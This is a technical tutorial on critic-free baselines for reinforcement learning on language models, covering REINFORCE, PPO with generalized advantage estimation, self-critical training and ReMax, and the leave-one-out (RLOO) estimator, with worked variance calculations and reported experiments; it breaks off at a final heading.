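# Critic-free baselines for reinforcement learning on text: greedy, leave-one-out and group-normalised rewards

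## Policy gradients, baselines and critics when a text gets one score

Reinforcement learning trains a language model on its own output. The model writes an answer to a prompt, a person or separate program scores it, and the training algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. Developers use it late in training, when the model already writes fluent text, to make the model more helpful or better at tasks such as mathematics.

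Usually the whole text gets a single score, though a solution may run to four hundred tokens (the words and word fragments that a model produces one at a time). An update computed from such scores is right on average, but each single update is very noisy. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), for years the standard method, reduces the noise by training another network, the critic, to predict the score while the text is still unfinished. Self-critical training, ReMax, RLOO and GRPO do not use a critic. They compare a text's score with the scores of other texts that the same model writes for the same prompt. All five methods build on a gradient formula from 1992 and on a short proof about what one may subtract from a reward.

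### Prompt, response and reward

Let x be the prompt and y the response, a sequence of tokens y₁, …, y_T. The model samples each token from a distribution that depends on the prompt and the tokens already written. The product of the token probabilities is π(y|x), the probability of the whole response. In reinforcement learning, π is called the policy, and its parameters θ are the weights of the network.

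A reward function assigns the pair a number r(x, y). The reward is terminal if it is given only when the response is complete. Han and Hu (2026), in *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation*, write this as a reward of zero at every token except the end-of-sequence marker, which receives the full reward. Some rewards are verifiable. For example, a program can check the final answer and return 1 or 0. Others come from a reward model, a network that imitates human judgement. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, built an early reward model for a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2. They showed people four candidate responses, asked them to pick the best, and trained a network to score the chosen response above the rest.

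A learned reward has a known weakness. The reward model is reliable only on text that resembles its training data, and a policy that maximises the score alone can drift to strange responses on which the reward model errs. Ziegler and colleagues therefore trained on a modified reward:

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log [π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)]

Here π_ref is a reference model, normally a frozen copy of the policy from before reinforcement learning, and β scales the deduction for departing from it. If the policy makes a response ten times as probable as the reference model does, the deduction is about 2.3β. The average of the logarithm over the policy's own responses is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two models, which is why the deduction is called a KL penalty.

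Ziegler and colleagues used the penalty to encourage variety in the output and to keep the policy in the region where the reward model is valid. In their style tasks, the penalty was also part of the task, since people judged only the style and the penalty kept the text coherent and on topic. *Back to Basics* (Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues, 2024), which argues for simpler methods than PPO, also calls the penalty crucial, because text degrades without it.

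The logarithm of a product is a sum, so the penalty splits exactly into one piece per token. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which each token carries its own piece of the penalty and the reward model's score comes at the end. So only r is strictly terminal, and R also includes small penalties along the way. Here R stands for the total that training maximises, with or without a penalty.

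### REINFORCE

The quantity to increase is J(θ), the average of R over prompts and over the responses that the policy writes. Nobody can compute it exactly, because the number of possible responses is far too large to enumerate. Nor can one differentiate the reward directly: a check that returns 0 or 1 has no useful slope. But for a reward without a KL penalty, θ affects the average only through the probabilities of the responses, and those do have a gradient. For one prompt, writing π(y) for π(y|x):

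∇J = Σ_y R(y) ∇π(y)

= Σ_y π(y) R(y) ∇log π(y)

= E[R(y) ∇log π(y)]

The step to the middle line uses the identity ∇log π = ∇π / π. The result is an average over responses sampled from the policy, so a few samples can estimate it.

The vector ∇log π(y) is called the score vector, a term from statistics that is unrelated to the reward model's score. A small step along it makes y more probable. Because log π(y) is a sum over tokens, the score vector is a sum of T token gradients, which backpropagation computes. The algorithm samples a response, obtains R, multiplies the score vector by R, and moves the parameters a little in the resulting direction.

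*Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning* (Williams, 1992) named this family of estimators REINFORCE, an acronym for "REward Increment = Nonnegative Factor × Offset Reinforcement × Characteristic Eligibility". The characteristic eligibility is one component of the score vector. The paper is about small networks of randomly firing units, but it includes a version for episodes of many steps that end in a single reward, as when a language model's text gets one score. Williams also proved that the estimate is unbiased, meaning that its average over many samples equals the true gradient.

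The KL-shaped reward contains π, so R also depends on θ. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) shows this dependence by writing θ as a subscript on the reward. Differentiating J therefore produces an extra term, E[∇R(y)], which equals −β E[∇log π(y)]. The score vector ∇log π(y) has mean zero under π, which makes this term zero and also makes baselines possible. The REINFORCE formula therefore stays the same.

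### Subtracting a baseline

The REINFORCE gradient estimate is unbiased, but it can still be very noisy. Suppose a wrong answer earns 10 and a right answer earns 11. Each update then raises the probability of whatever the policy wrote, almost as much for wrong answers as for right ones, so it takes a great many samples for the policy to reliably favour right answers. Subtracting 10 from every reward would remove most of this noise without changing how the responses rank.

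The number one takes off is the baseline, b, and the difference R − b is the advantage. The proof that this does no harm to the expected gradient takes three lines. Provided b does not depend on the sampled response y:

E[b ∇log π(y)] = b Σ_y π(y) ∇log π(y)

= b Σ_y ∇π(y)

= b ∇ Σ_y π(y) = b ∇1 = 0

*Self-critical Sequence Training for Image Captioning* (Rennie, Marcheret and colleagues, 2016) makes this argument for captioning models. The probabilities of all responses add up to 1 whatever the parameters are, so pushing every response up by the same amount cancels out on average.

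The baseline b may depend on the prompt. It may also depend on θ, as Rennie and colleagues point out, and so change during training. It may even use the rewards of other responses to the same prompt because, as Han and Hu note, independently drawn responses carry no information about one another once the prompt is fixed. But if b uses y's own reward, it can no longer be moved outside the sum, and the first step of the proof fails. In the extreme case b = R(y), every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing.

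Infinitely many baselines are therefore valid, and all give the same expected gradient. Williams stated that the analysis gives no reason to prefer one over another, but baselines can be compared by the variance of the gradient estimates they produce.

### How much noise a baseline removes

A single response contributes its score vector times R − b. A rough measure of the noise is how large that multiplier tends to be, in mean square. For one prompt, let μ be the mean reward of the policy's responses and σ² the variance of the reward. With a fixed b,

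E(R − b)² = σ² + (μ − b)²

If we write R − b as (R − μ) + (μ − b) and square it, the cross term averages to zero, leaving an average of σ² + (μ − b)². The σ² term comes from random sampling, and no fixed baseline can change it. The second term is the squared distance between the baseline and the mean reward, which is zero when b = μ.

Suppose a policy answers a prompt correctly with probability 0.3, and the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, with no KL penalty. Then μ = 0.3 and σ² = 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. The mean squared multiplier is 0.21 + 0.09 = 0.30 without a baseline and 0.21 with b = 0.3. Without a baseline, a correct response has weight 1 and a wrong one has weight 0, so on average seven samples in ten contribute nothing to the update. With the baseline, the weights are +0.7 and −0.3, so every sample contributes.

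The reduction is a modest 30 per cent because the prompt is hard. For a reward of 0 or 1 and a success rate p, the value is p without a baseline and p(1 − p) with b = p, so the baseline reduces it by a fraction p. On a prompt that the policy gets right nine times in ten, the baseline reduces the value from 0.90 to 0.09. If the rewards on the hard prompt were 10 and 11 instead of 0 and 1, the value would be 106.3 without a baseline and 0.21 with b = 10.3.

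A badly placed baseline can leave the mean squared multiplier unchanged or increase it. Ahmadian and colleagues describe the option that needs the least computation, a running average of training rewards across all prompts. Suppose that average is 0.6 because most prompts are easier than this one. The mean squared multiplier is then 0.21 + (0.3 − 0.6)² = 0.30, the same as with no baseline. If the average were 0.8, the multiplier's mean square would be 0.46, which is worse than with no baseline. Prompts differ a good deal in difficulty, so it is better to estimate μ separately for each.

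This arithmetic assumes that the length of the score vector is unrelated to the reward. Only then does the mean squared size of the gradient estimate, E[(R − b)² ‖∇log π(y)‖²], factor into a reward term and a score-vector term. The assumption can fail for real text. If wrong answers tend to have more tokens, for example, their score vectors add up more token gradients and may well be longer, so errors in their multipliers matter more. *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Mishra, Chakraborty and Kapusuzoglu, 2026) calls the expected reward the variance-minimising baseline, which is true only under this assumption. *Variance Reduction Techniques for Gradient Estimates in Reinforcement Learning* (Greensmith, Bartlett and Baxter, 2001) proves a more general result of the same form: the variance for any baseline is the lowest achievable variance plus a weighted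 squared distance from the best baseline, which in general is not μ. The simple formula is still a good guide to how baselines behave, but its values are not measured gradient variances.

### One action per token, or one per response

In reinforcement learning, a learner in one state takes an action and moves to a new state. Text fits this description in two ways.

In the token-level formulation, the state is the prompt plus everything written so far, and the action is the next token. The transition is deterministic because the new state is the old text with that token appended. PPO uses this formulation. In the whole-response formulation, there is one state, the prompt, and one action, the entire response. This is a bandit problem, named after the slot machine, where one pull brings one payout.

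If the reward is terminal and the baseline depends only on the prompt, the gradient is the same whether each token or the whole response is treated as the action. Mishra and colleagues explain that no reward arrives before the end, so the total still to come is R at every token, and every token's gradient is multiplied by the same R − b. These terms sum to R − b times the score vector of the whole response. Because the multiplier is shared, the opening pleasantries, the decisive step and the closing sentence of a solution all receive equal credit.

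The token-level formulation does allow two refinements. If a KL penalty is spread over the tokens, the token-level estimate leaves out the penalties on earlier tokens, which the current token cannot influence. More importantly, the baseline can depend on the text so far. The three-line proof also works for a single token with the prefix held fixed, because the probabilities of the possible next tokens sum to 1.

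To illustrate how much such a baseline could help, suppose that the policy chooses between two approaches halfway through the solution in the running example. One time in three it picks a good approach and then succeeds with probability 0.8; otherwise it picks a bad one and succeeds with probability 0.05. The overall success rate is still 0.3. For the tokens after the choice, a baseline of 0.8 on the good branch and 0.05 on the bad one gives a mean squared multiplier of 0.085, compared with 0.21 for a baseline of 0.3 on both. Nothing changes for the tokens before the choice.

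Ahmadian and colleagues argue that language models don't need this refinement, because with deterministic transitions and no real reward before the end, the problem reduces to the bandit form. Researchers still disagree about whether this makes a critic unnecessary. A baseline of the branching kind requires a way to predict how a half-written solution will turn out.

### The critic and generalized advantage estimation

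PPO gets that estimate from its critic, a trained network that is often as large as the policy. The critic reads the state s_t, which is the prompt and the response before token t, and returns V(s_t), a prediction of the reward still to come if the current policy writes the rest. With a terminal reward, this is the expected final reward. In the running example, an accurate critic would return 0.3 at the prompt, then 0.8 or 0.05 after the fork.

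The critic learns by regression, alongside the policy. In *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), who developed PPO on simulated robots and Atari games, used the squared difference between the critic's prediction and a target return as the loss. Training a critic takes extra memory that REINFORCE does not need, according to *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, a tutorial by Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026) that compares PPO with REINFORCE.

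PPO turns these predictions into advantages by looking at how they change from one token to the next:

δ_t = r_t + V(s_{t+1}) − V(s_t)

In this formula, r_t is the reward attached to token t. The general version multiplies V(s_{t+1}) by a discount factor, which both Ziegler and colleagues and Ahmadian and colleagues set to 1 for text. With a terminal reward, r_t is zero until the last token. No text follows that token, so its δ_t is R minus the critic's last prediction. For every earlier token, δ_t is the amount by which that token raised or lowered the predicted reward.

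Using δ_t alone as the advantage is pure bootstrapping: the critic's next prediction replaces the outcome that the policy went on to obtain. The estimate has low variance because it does not depend on how the remaining tokens are sampled, but it is only as good as the critic. If the critic's prediction does not change at the token where the policy chooses the good approach, that token gets no credit, however many samples one collects.

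Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, proposed a dial between the critic's predictions and the observed return. One can follow the actual response for one token and then trust the critic, or for two tokens, or for any number k. Generalized advantage estimation (GAE) takes a weighted average of all these estimates, giving the k-token estimate a weight proportional to λ^(k−1), with λ between 0 and 1. The average simplifies to

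Â_t = δ_t + λ δ_{t+1} + λ² δ_{t+2} + …

At λ = 0 only δ_t remains. At λ = 1 the intermediate predictions cancel in pairs, and for a terminal reward the whole sum collapses to

Â_t = R − V(s_t)

Suppose a correct response took the good branch, and the critic returns 0.3 up to the fork and 0.8 from there to the end. With λ = 0, the token at the fork has an advantage of 0.5, the last token has 0.2, and all the others have zero. With λ = 1, every token up to and including the fork has 0.7 and every later token has 0.2. *Lecture 4* of Lambert's course on training language models after pre-training gives 0.95 as a typical setting. At that value, a change in the critic's prediction counts almost fully for the tokens just before it and less for earlier ones. A hundred tokens back, its weight is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.006.

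In the 2015 paper, Schulman and colleagues analysed how λ affects bias and variance. With no discounting, λ = 1 gives an unbiased gradient however inaccurate the critic is, but its variance is higher. A λ below 1 lowers the variance but introduces bias whenever the critic's predictions are off. They considered bias the more serious problem because more data averages out noise but not bias, so a biased method can settle on a poor solution even with unlimited samples.

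At λ = 1, the critic is only a baseline, so its errors make the gradient noisier but do not bias it. With a terminal reward, its advantage still differs from that of whole-response REINFORCE because the number subtracted from R can change from token to token. The comparison between PPO and the critic-free methods is cleanest at this setting, because both use the observed reward and differ only in what they subtract.

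PPO's other component, the clipped update, limits how far the policy moves. PPO usually takes several gradient steps on each batch of responses, so it weights each token's advantage by the ratio of the token's current probability to its probability when the policy generated it. Clipping removes the incentive to push that ratio beyond 1 ± ε in the direction the advantage favours. Schulman and colleagues used ε = 0.2 in the 2017 paper. With a single step on fresh responses, every ratio equals 1 and, as Lambert notes, clipping has no effect.

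## The greedy output as baseline in self-critical training and ReMax

A good baseline is close to the mean reward for the prompt, but training a critic to find one is computationally demanding. In 2016, Rennie and colleagues proposed self-critical sequence training (SCST), a method for image captioning that needs less compute. The model writes one extra response by taking the most probable token at every step, and the reward of that greedy response is the baseline. Li, Xu and colleagues (2023) used the same baseline in *ReMax* for language models trained on human preferences, without citing the captioning paper.

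### From a learned baseline to a greedy one

The captioning models of the time were small recurrent networks that wrote a sentence describing an image. Researchers first trained them to predict the next word of human captions, which left two problems. In training the network mostly continued human sentences, but in use it had to continue its own, so early mistakes led to further ones. Researchers also ranked the finished models by metrics such as CIDEr, which measures how well a caption agrees with several human captions of the same image. Next-word prediction does not optimise CIDEr directly, and CIDEr is not differentiable.

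REINFORCE deals with both, because the model learns from its own sentences and the reward doesn't have to be differentiable. *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks* (Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues, 2015) applied it to text generation in a method called MIXER. MIXER trains a predictor to estimate future reward from the context so far, and subtracts that estimate as a baseline. In PPO's terms, this predictor is a critic at λ = 1.

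SCST keeps the REINFORCE update and drops the predictor. For each training image, the algorithm goes through four steps:

1. Sample a caption y from the policy, drawing each word at random according to its probability.
2. Write a second caption ŷ for the same image, always taking the most probable word.
3. Score both against the human captions, which gives r(y) and r(ŷ).
4. Multiply the score vector of y by r(y) − r(ŷ) and update the parameters.

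If the sampled caption scores 0.9 and the greedy one 1.1, the advantage is −0.2, and the update makes the sampled caption less probable. If the sample had scored 1.4, its advantage would have been +0.3.

Rennie and colleagues also show how the update changes the raw score that the network assigns to each word in the vocabulary before computing probabilities. If a sampled word had probability q, its raw score changes in proportion to (1 − q) times the advantage. The raw scores of all other words move the opposite way, each in proportion to that word's probability. When a sampled caption earns a higher reward than the greedy one, its least probable words therefore get the largest increases in raw score.

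The gradient estimate stays unbiased because greedy decoding is deterministic. The image and the parameters determine the greedy caption, regardless of which caption the policy samples, so r(ŷ) is a constant in the three-line proof. The algorithm does not differentiate it. Occasionally the policy samples the greedy caption itself, which then has an advantage of zero. This does not bias the estimate, because the baseline would have been the same for any other sample.

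### Training the model to beat its own test-time output

Rennie and colleagues also chose the greedy caption because it is what the current model would output in use, so a sampled caption gets a positive weight only if it scores higher than that output. They argued that this aligns training with use by forcing the model to improve under the decoding method used at test time.

On average, though, SCST moves the parameters in the same direction as REINFORCE with any other valid baseline. That direction raises the mean reward of sampled captions and does not depend on the greedy caption, so any special benefit at test time could come only from the noise around the average.

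The paper's own results also suggest this. Beam search, which keeps several partial captions instead of one, usually finds a slightly better caption than greedy decoding. Before reinforcement learning, it raised the CIDEr score of one attention-based model from 97.9 to 99.4. It added only 0.3 points after SCST, 0.3 after plain REINFORCE, and 0.1 after REINFORCE with a learned baseline. A small gain after SCST would be expected if training had tuned the model to greedy decoding, but the gain was no larger after the two methods that don't use the greedy baseline.

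### A baseline for every prefix

SCST subtracts the same baseline at every word. Rennie and colleagues also describe a time-dependent version. For the word at position t, the algorithm keeps the sampled words before t, completes the sentence greedily and uses the reward of the result as the baseline. This baseline depends only on words already written, so the gradient estimate remains unbiased. It also estimates the final reward of a half-written text without a critic.

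In the running example, the policy succeeds with probability 0.8 after a good choice of approach and 0.05 after a bad one. Suppose the greedy completion is right on the good branch and wrong on the bad one. The baselines after the choice are then 1 and 0, and the mean squared multiplier is 0.20 on the good branch and 0.05 on the bad one, or 0.10 on average. An exact critic would give 0.085, and the best single baseline for the prompt gives 0.21. These crude greedy baselines could therefore capture most of the benefit of an exact critic, but a solution of four hundred tokens would need about four hundred greedy completions.

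A more radical version, "True" SCST, also replaces the observed reward r(y). It follows the sampled text for n more words, completes the rest greedily, and uses the reward of the resulting text instead. This amounts to bootstrapping with the greedy decoder as the critic, and it likewise reduces variance but adds some bias.

On captions, neither version brought a significant further gain, and a learned correction to the greedy baseline did not help either. Captions are short, so there may be little to gain from crediting their words separately, which makes the result a poor guide to long solutions. *Self-critical n-step Training for Image Captioning* (2019) later developed an n-step form of the method.

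### The captioning experiment

Rennie and colleagues tested SCST on COCO, a collection of photographs with five human captions each. They trained on 113,287 images and tested on 5,000. The main comparison used an attention-based network and four random seeds. It isolates the effect of the baseline unusually well, because the three methods share a reward and an update rule and differ only in what they subtract from the reward.

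| Baseline | Mean CIDEr | Standard deviation over seeds |
|---|---|---|
| None (plain REINFORCE) | 110.4 | 0.5 |
| Learned | 113.2 | 0.2 |
| Greedy caption | 113.8 | 0.3 |

Most of the improvement came from reinforcement learning itself, since the model had started at about 98. A learned baseline added 2.8 points to plain REINFORCE, and the greedy baseline added another 0.6. Rennie and colleagues report that this last gain is statistically significant on every metric but one, though at the lenient 10 per cent level. The order was the same for a simpler network without attention, which scored 101.9 with MIXER without its baseline, 104.9 with full MIXER and 106.3 with SCST. The experiment shows that a baseline that needs no training can match a trained one on short texts, and perhaps slightly beat it.

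The researchers also measured the variance of the gradient, which was generally lower with the greedy baseline than with the learned one but much higher in the first epoch (the first pass through the training images). Most sampled captions scored well below the greedy caption during that epoch, so b lay far above μ, which made the second term of the mean squared multiplier, σ² + (μ − b)², large.

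A better baseline does not fix a faulty reward. When Rennie and colleagues left the end-of-sentence marker out of the CIDEr computation, fragments such as "with a" scored highly and the model learned to produce them. Counting the marker as a word solved the problem.

On the official COCO test server, a combination of four SCST-trained models scored 114.7, against a previous best of 104.9. Luo (2020), in *A Better Variant of Self-Critical Sequence Training*, describes SCST as the standard way to train captioning models and lists uses in summarisation, reading comprehension and speech recognition.

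### ReMax

ReMax applies the same four steps to a language model, with a learned reward model in place of CIDEr. The name combines REINFORCE with argmax, which here means picking the most probable token. The algorithm takes one gradient step per batch and has no critic, and no clipping or GAE parameter to tune.

Li and colleagues wanted a baseline that adapts to each prompt because reward model scores vary widely across prompts. In one batch from Llama-2-7B, the rewards ranged from −14.25 to 7.25, and after a full epoch of training they still ranged from about −8 to 7.6. The greedy response's reward gives each prompt its own baseline, which changes with the policy.

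The greedy baseline applies only to the reward model's score. Li and colleagues tried two ways of handling the KL penalty. In the one-step version, each token's advantage includes only that token's own penalty. In the full-step version, it also includes the penalties on all later tokens. Because each token influences the text after it, only the full-step version matches the gradient of the penalised reward, but its longer sum is noisier. Both versions worked on Llama-2-7B, with the penalty coefficient β ten times smaller in the full-step version.

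The paper proves that the ReMax gradient is unbiased, by the same argument as for SCST. The proof assumes that training responses are sampled exactly from the policy. Li and colleagues used top-p sampling at 0.9, which discards the least probable tokens at each step, so their samples only approximately followed the policy's distribution.

The ReMax paper also derives an upper bound on the variance of the gradient estimate, 4 r_max² T² S² / N, where r_max is the largest possible reward in absolute value, T is the response length, S is a limit on the size of one token's gradient, and N is the number of prompts in the batch. This bound is not evidence that the baseline helps, because the same reasoning without a baseline gives a bound four times smaller. The absolute value of R − b can reach 2 r_max, while that of R can reach only r_max. The paper also proves convergence for a simplified policy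 with separate parameters for every prefix. The proof relies on the gradient estimate being unbiased and having bounded variance, so it would also work with other bounded baselines that keep the estimate unbiased.

The result that does concern variance reduction covers a prompt with just two possible responses. Let their rewards be r₁ > r₂ > 0, and let p be the policy's probability of the better one. The greedy baseline then gives a lower variance than no baseline if

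p < 1/2 + r₂ / [2(r₁ − r₂)]

With rewards of 11 and 10, the right-hand side is 5.5, so the baseline always helps. As r₂ approaches zero, the limit falls to 1/2. When the better response's probability is below that limit, the greedy response is the worse one, so the baseline is also close to zero. With rewards of 1 and 0, the guarantee therefore covers only cases where the baseline is zero and has no effect.

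Li and colleagues acknowledge that the variance can rise once the better response dominates. They note that a mean-reward baseline has the same problem, although its limit is higher, at 2/3 + r₂ / [3(r₁ − r₂)]. They also see an advantage in slower learning at that stage, since it may keep the policy from exploiting errors in the reward model. This argument is weaker for a verifiable reward, where the aim is usually to get the policy from mostly right to nearly always right.

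### How well ReMax performed

The first experiments compared ReMax with REINFORCE without a baseline, on a public dataset of human preferences between assistant responses. With OPT-1.3B, plain REINFORCE diverged. Its gradients grew rapidly and its reward stayed poor. With Llama-2-7B it did not diverge, but training was unstable and ended at a lower reward than ReMax. These runs are good evidence that a baseline matters when rewards vary so much between prompts, but they do not show that the greedy baseline is better than other baselines.

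ReMax reached a reward comparable to PPO's on Llama-2-7B, and Li and colleagues report that it needed less memory and time. They then had GPT-4 compare the trained models' answers to 805 prompts from the AlpacaEval benchmark with those of the model before reinforcement learning. ReMax won 81.4 per cent of the comparisons, PPO won 78.3 per cent, and direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on recorded preferences without a separate reward model, won 68.3 per cent. Each figure has a standard error of roughly 1.5 points, so the lead over PPO is weak evidence that ReMax is better, though it is reasonable evidence that removing the critic did not do much harm.

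In a second set of experiments, Li and colleagues trained Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2, already a capable assistant, with a 13-billion-parameter reward model. The best run, on 20,000 prompts, raised the AlpacaEval win rate against an older OpenAI model from 92.78 to 94.78 per cent, and the score on MT-Bench, a multi-turn conversation test that GPT-4 marks out of ten, from 7.516 to 7.739. With 40,000 prompts from the same source, almost all of the gain disappeared, which they attributed to over-optimisation of the reward. They used one random seed here and did not run PPO, so the results don't show how much of the effect came from the baseline and how much from the reward model and the prompts.

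*OR Else* (July 2026), a paper on limiting the size of policy updates, still cites ReMax alongside Ahmadian and colleagues' work on RLOO. Li and colleagues' ReMax experiments did not include RLOO or GRPO, so they don't show how a greedy baseline compares with a group average on language models.

### Where the greedy baseline fails

A baseline reduces the mean squared multiplier only if it lies closer to the mean reward than zero does. When the reward is either 0 or 1, the greedy baseline is also either 0 or 1, and on a hard prompt neither value reduces the mean squared multiplier.

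For the prompt that the policy answers correctly three times in ten, a wrong greedy answer gives a baseline of 0 and leaves the mean squared multiplier at 0.30, the same as with no baseline. If the greedy answer is right, the baseline is 1 and the mean squared multiplier rises to 0.21 + 0.49 = 0.70. Correct samples then have an advantage of zero and contribute nothing. Wrong samples have an advantage of −1, so seven updates in ten push the policy away from the sampled answer, and none pushes it directly towards a right one.

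A policy can be wrong most of the time and still have a correct greedy answer. In the running example, the policy takes the good approach one time in three. If the rest of its attempts are split among several bad approaches, each less likely than the good one, the greedy response takes the good approach and probably succeeds.

The mean squared multiplier changes with the difficulty of the prompt as follows:

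| Chance that a sample is correct | No baseline | Mean reward as baseline | Greedy answer wrong | Greedy answer right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| 0.3 | 0.30 | 0.21 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.90 | 0.10 |

In the table, the greedy baseline helps only on easy prompts with a correct greedy answer, where it is almost as good as the mean. The two-response analysis in the ReMax paper is even less favourable for easy prompts, because the single wrong response is rare and has a large score vector, which amplifies its noise. The table probably describes language models better, since they have many possible right and wrong responses, each of them improbable.

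The problem is less severe with graded rewards, such as a CIDEr score or a reward model's output. These can take values all along a scale, so the greedy response's reward may well be close to the average, although it was not in the first epoch of the captioning experiment.

The greedy baseline also requires generating a full extra response, which contributes no gradient of its own. REINFORCE averages over responses sampled from the policy, and the greedy response is not sampled, so the algorithm uses only its reward. Li and colleagues reduced this computation by cutting the greedy response short. On Llama-2-7B, a limit of 128 tokens instead of 256 gave comparable results, while a limit of 64 did markedly worse. The estimate stays unbiased because the shortened response is still independent of the sampled one. But this method needs a reward model that can score partial answers. A program that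 checks the final result would usually give a truncated solution 0, which is the same as having no baseline.

The greedy response could be replaced by a second random sample, with that sample's reward as the baseline. When Luo tried this in captioning, CIDEr fell from 122.7 to 122.1. The drop is small, equal to the range across five SCST runs of the same architecture under a longer training schedule (127.0 to 127.6), but its direction is plausible because a single random reward is a noisy estimate of the mean. It gives a mean squared multiplier of 2σ², or 0.42 on the hard prompt. The greedy reward is a better baseline than a single random reward only when it lies within one standard deviation σ of the mean. A random sample can also supply a gradient, which the greedy response cannot, and Luo obtained better captions than SCST by averaging the rewards of several random samples.

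## The leave-one-out baseline

The policy samples K responses to a prompt, and the leave-one-out baseline for each response is the mean reward of the other K − 1. Each response contributes to the update, and its reward is also used in the baselines for the others.

### How the estimator works

Write R_i for the reward of response y_i. Its baseline is

b_i = (sum of R_j over all j ≠ i) / (K − 1)

and the gradient estimate for the prompt is the average over the group:

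ĝ = (1/K) Σ_i (R_i − b_i) ∇log π(y_i)

Suppose the policy writes four responses and only one is correct. The other three earn 0, so the correct response has a baseline of 0 and an advantage of 1. Each wrong response has a baseline of 1/3 and an advantage of −1/3. With two correct responses, the advantages are 2/3 and −2/3. A correct response therefore gets a larger advantage when it is rarer in its group. The advantages in a group always add up to zero.

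If all four responses get the same reward, every advantage is zero and the prompt contributes nothing to the update. For a prompt with a success rate of 0.3, this happens in about 25 per cent of groups of four and 6 per cent of groups of eight.

The estimate is unbiased because the policy samples the responses independently. For any other response j in the group, the average of a product is then the product of the averages, as *The Elements of Differentiable Programming* (2024) sets out:

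E[R_j ∇log π(y_i)] = E[R_j] E[∇log π(y_i)] = 0

The second factor is the mean of the score vector, which is zero. The baseline b_i contains only such terms, so subtracting it leaves the expected gradient unchanged. The argument would not hold for a response's own reward, because R_i and ∇log π(y_i) both depend on y_i, and the average of their product is the gradient that the algorithm estimates.

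### Subtracting the mean of the whole group

It is simpler to compute one mean for the group, R̄, and subtract it from every reward. This baseline does include the response's own reward, but the damage turns out to be slight. The group mean is a mixture of the response's reward and its leave-one-out baseline:

R̄ = [R_i + (K − 1) b_i] / K

Subtracting both sides from R_i gives

R_i − R̄ = [(K − 1)/K] (R_i − b_i)

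This holds for every response in every group, so the two gradient estimates point in the same direction. The estimate that uses the full mean is (K − 1)/K times as long as the other, or 1/2 for a group of two and 15/16 for a group of sixteen. Dividing the sum by K − 1 instead of K removes the difference, and *The Elements of Differentiable Programming* recommends this form as slightly more convenient to program. If K never changes, a larger learning rate has the same effect. GRPO subtracts the full group mean, so without its division by the standard deviation it would be the leave-one-out method with a different learning rate.

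The factor matters more if groups differ in size. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *DR. KERNEL*, trained language models to write fast programs for graphics processors. The model had up to three turns per task and saw test results and timings between turns. It made sixteen attempts at each task, but some ended early or ran out of room, so later turns had fewer attempts to compare. Subtracting the full mean shrinks the updates from small groups more than from large ones, and the leave-one-out baseline avoids this.

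With an 8-billion-parameter model, the leave-one-out version produced more programs that were correct and at least as fast as the reference at each turn. The GRPO version stopped improving after roughly 200 training steps. Liu and colleagues also argue that the full mean weakens learning from rare successes, because a success raises its own baseline. It does, but the full mean shrinks all the advantages in a group by the same factor, so the balance between successes and failures stays the same. For a full group of sixteen, the leave-one-out correction is only about 7 per cent. If it explains the gap in results, most of the effect must come from the smaller groups.

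### From hidden variables to language models

The estimator is older than its use on language models. *CARMS* (2021), a paper on gradient estimation, traces it to 2014 work by Salimans and Knowles on variational inference, a way of fitting statistical models with hidden variables. If these variables are discrete, one cannot differentiate through a sample of them, and REINFORCE is one of the few remaining ways to estimate the gradient.

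In *Variational Inference for Monte Carlo Objectives*, Mnih and Rezende (2016) addressed a related problem in which the training objective is the logarithm of an average over K samples. Differentiating this objective multiplies every sample's score vector by the same number, so a sample that explains the data well gets no more credit than a poor one in the same set. They gave each sample its own baseline by recomputing the objective with that sample's value replaced by an average of the others. This baseline depends only on the other K − 1 samples, so it introduces no bias. It has no parameters to learn and takes almost no extra computation.

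This differs slightly from the modern formula because the objective combines the samples inside a logarithm. Mnih and Rezende also found that a geometric mean of the other values worked slightly better than an arithmetic mean. Later researchers still credit them with the baseline, including Luo, and Kool, van Hoof and Welling in *Estimating Gradients for Discrete Distributions by Sampling Without Replacement* (2020). *Learning Hard Alignments with Variational Inference* (2017) uses the name "leave-one-out baseline" and adapts the baseline to sequences by comparing samples when they have produced the same number of tokens.

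Kool, van Hoof and Welling (2019), in *Buy 4 REINFORCE Samples, Get a Baseline for Free!*, applied the idea to the travelling salesman problem, which is to find the shortest tour through a set of points. Their network takes the points as input and generates a tour as a sequence, much as a language model generates a response. Sampling several tours per problem saves computation because the part of the network that processes the points runs only once. The other tours then provide the baseline without extra sampling.

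On problems with twenty points, they compared this with drawing one tour per problem and using either a batch average or the greedy tour as the baseline. Drawing several tours per problem gave the same performance with fewer distinct problems, which does not show that the method needs fewer tours in total.

Kool and colleagues got even better results by sampling without replacement, which never produces the same tour twice. The samples are then no longer independent, so the simple proof fails, and they had to reweight the samples to keep the estimate unbiased. The same caution applies to any scheme that deliberately makes the responses in a group differ.

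The estimator has had several names. Richter, Boustati and colleagues (2020), in *VarGrad*, derived it from a different loss function and named it after that loss. *CARMS* uses the abbreviation LOORF, and Titsias and Shi (2021), in *Double Control Variates for Gradient Estimation in Discrete Latent Variable Models*, call it RLOO, for REINFORCE leave-one-out. In 2024, Ahmadian and colleagues applied the method under that name to training language models on human preferences, and reported better results than with PPO. They included the KL penalty in each response's reward. They preferred RLOO to ReMax because RLOO trains on every response it generates.

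More recent work applies the principle to models that act in several steps. In *Rethinking the Design of Reinforcement Learning-Based Deep Research Agents* (2025), every action in an episode shares one leave-one-out advantage. *DecompRL* (Decugis, Gloeckle and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to split a programming problem into functions and write eight versions of each function. These versions are combined into many complete programs. Because each version appears in many programs, its baseline uses only the rewards of programs that do not contain it.

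### The price of estimating the mean

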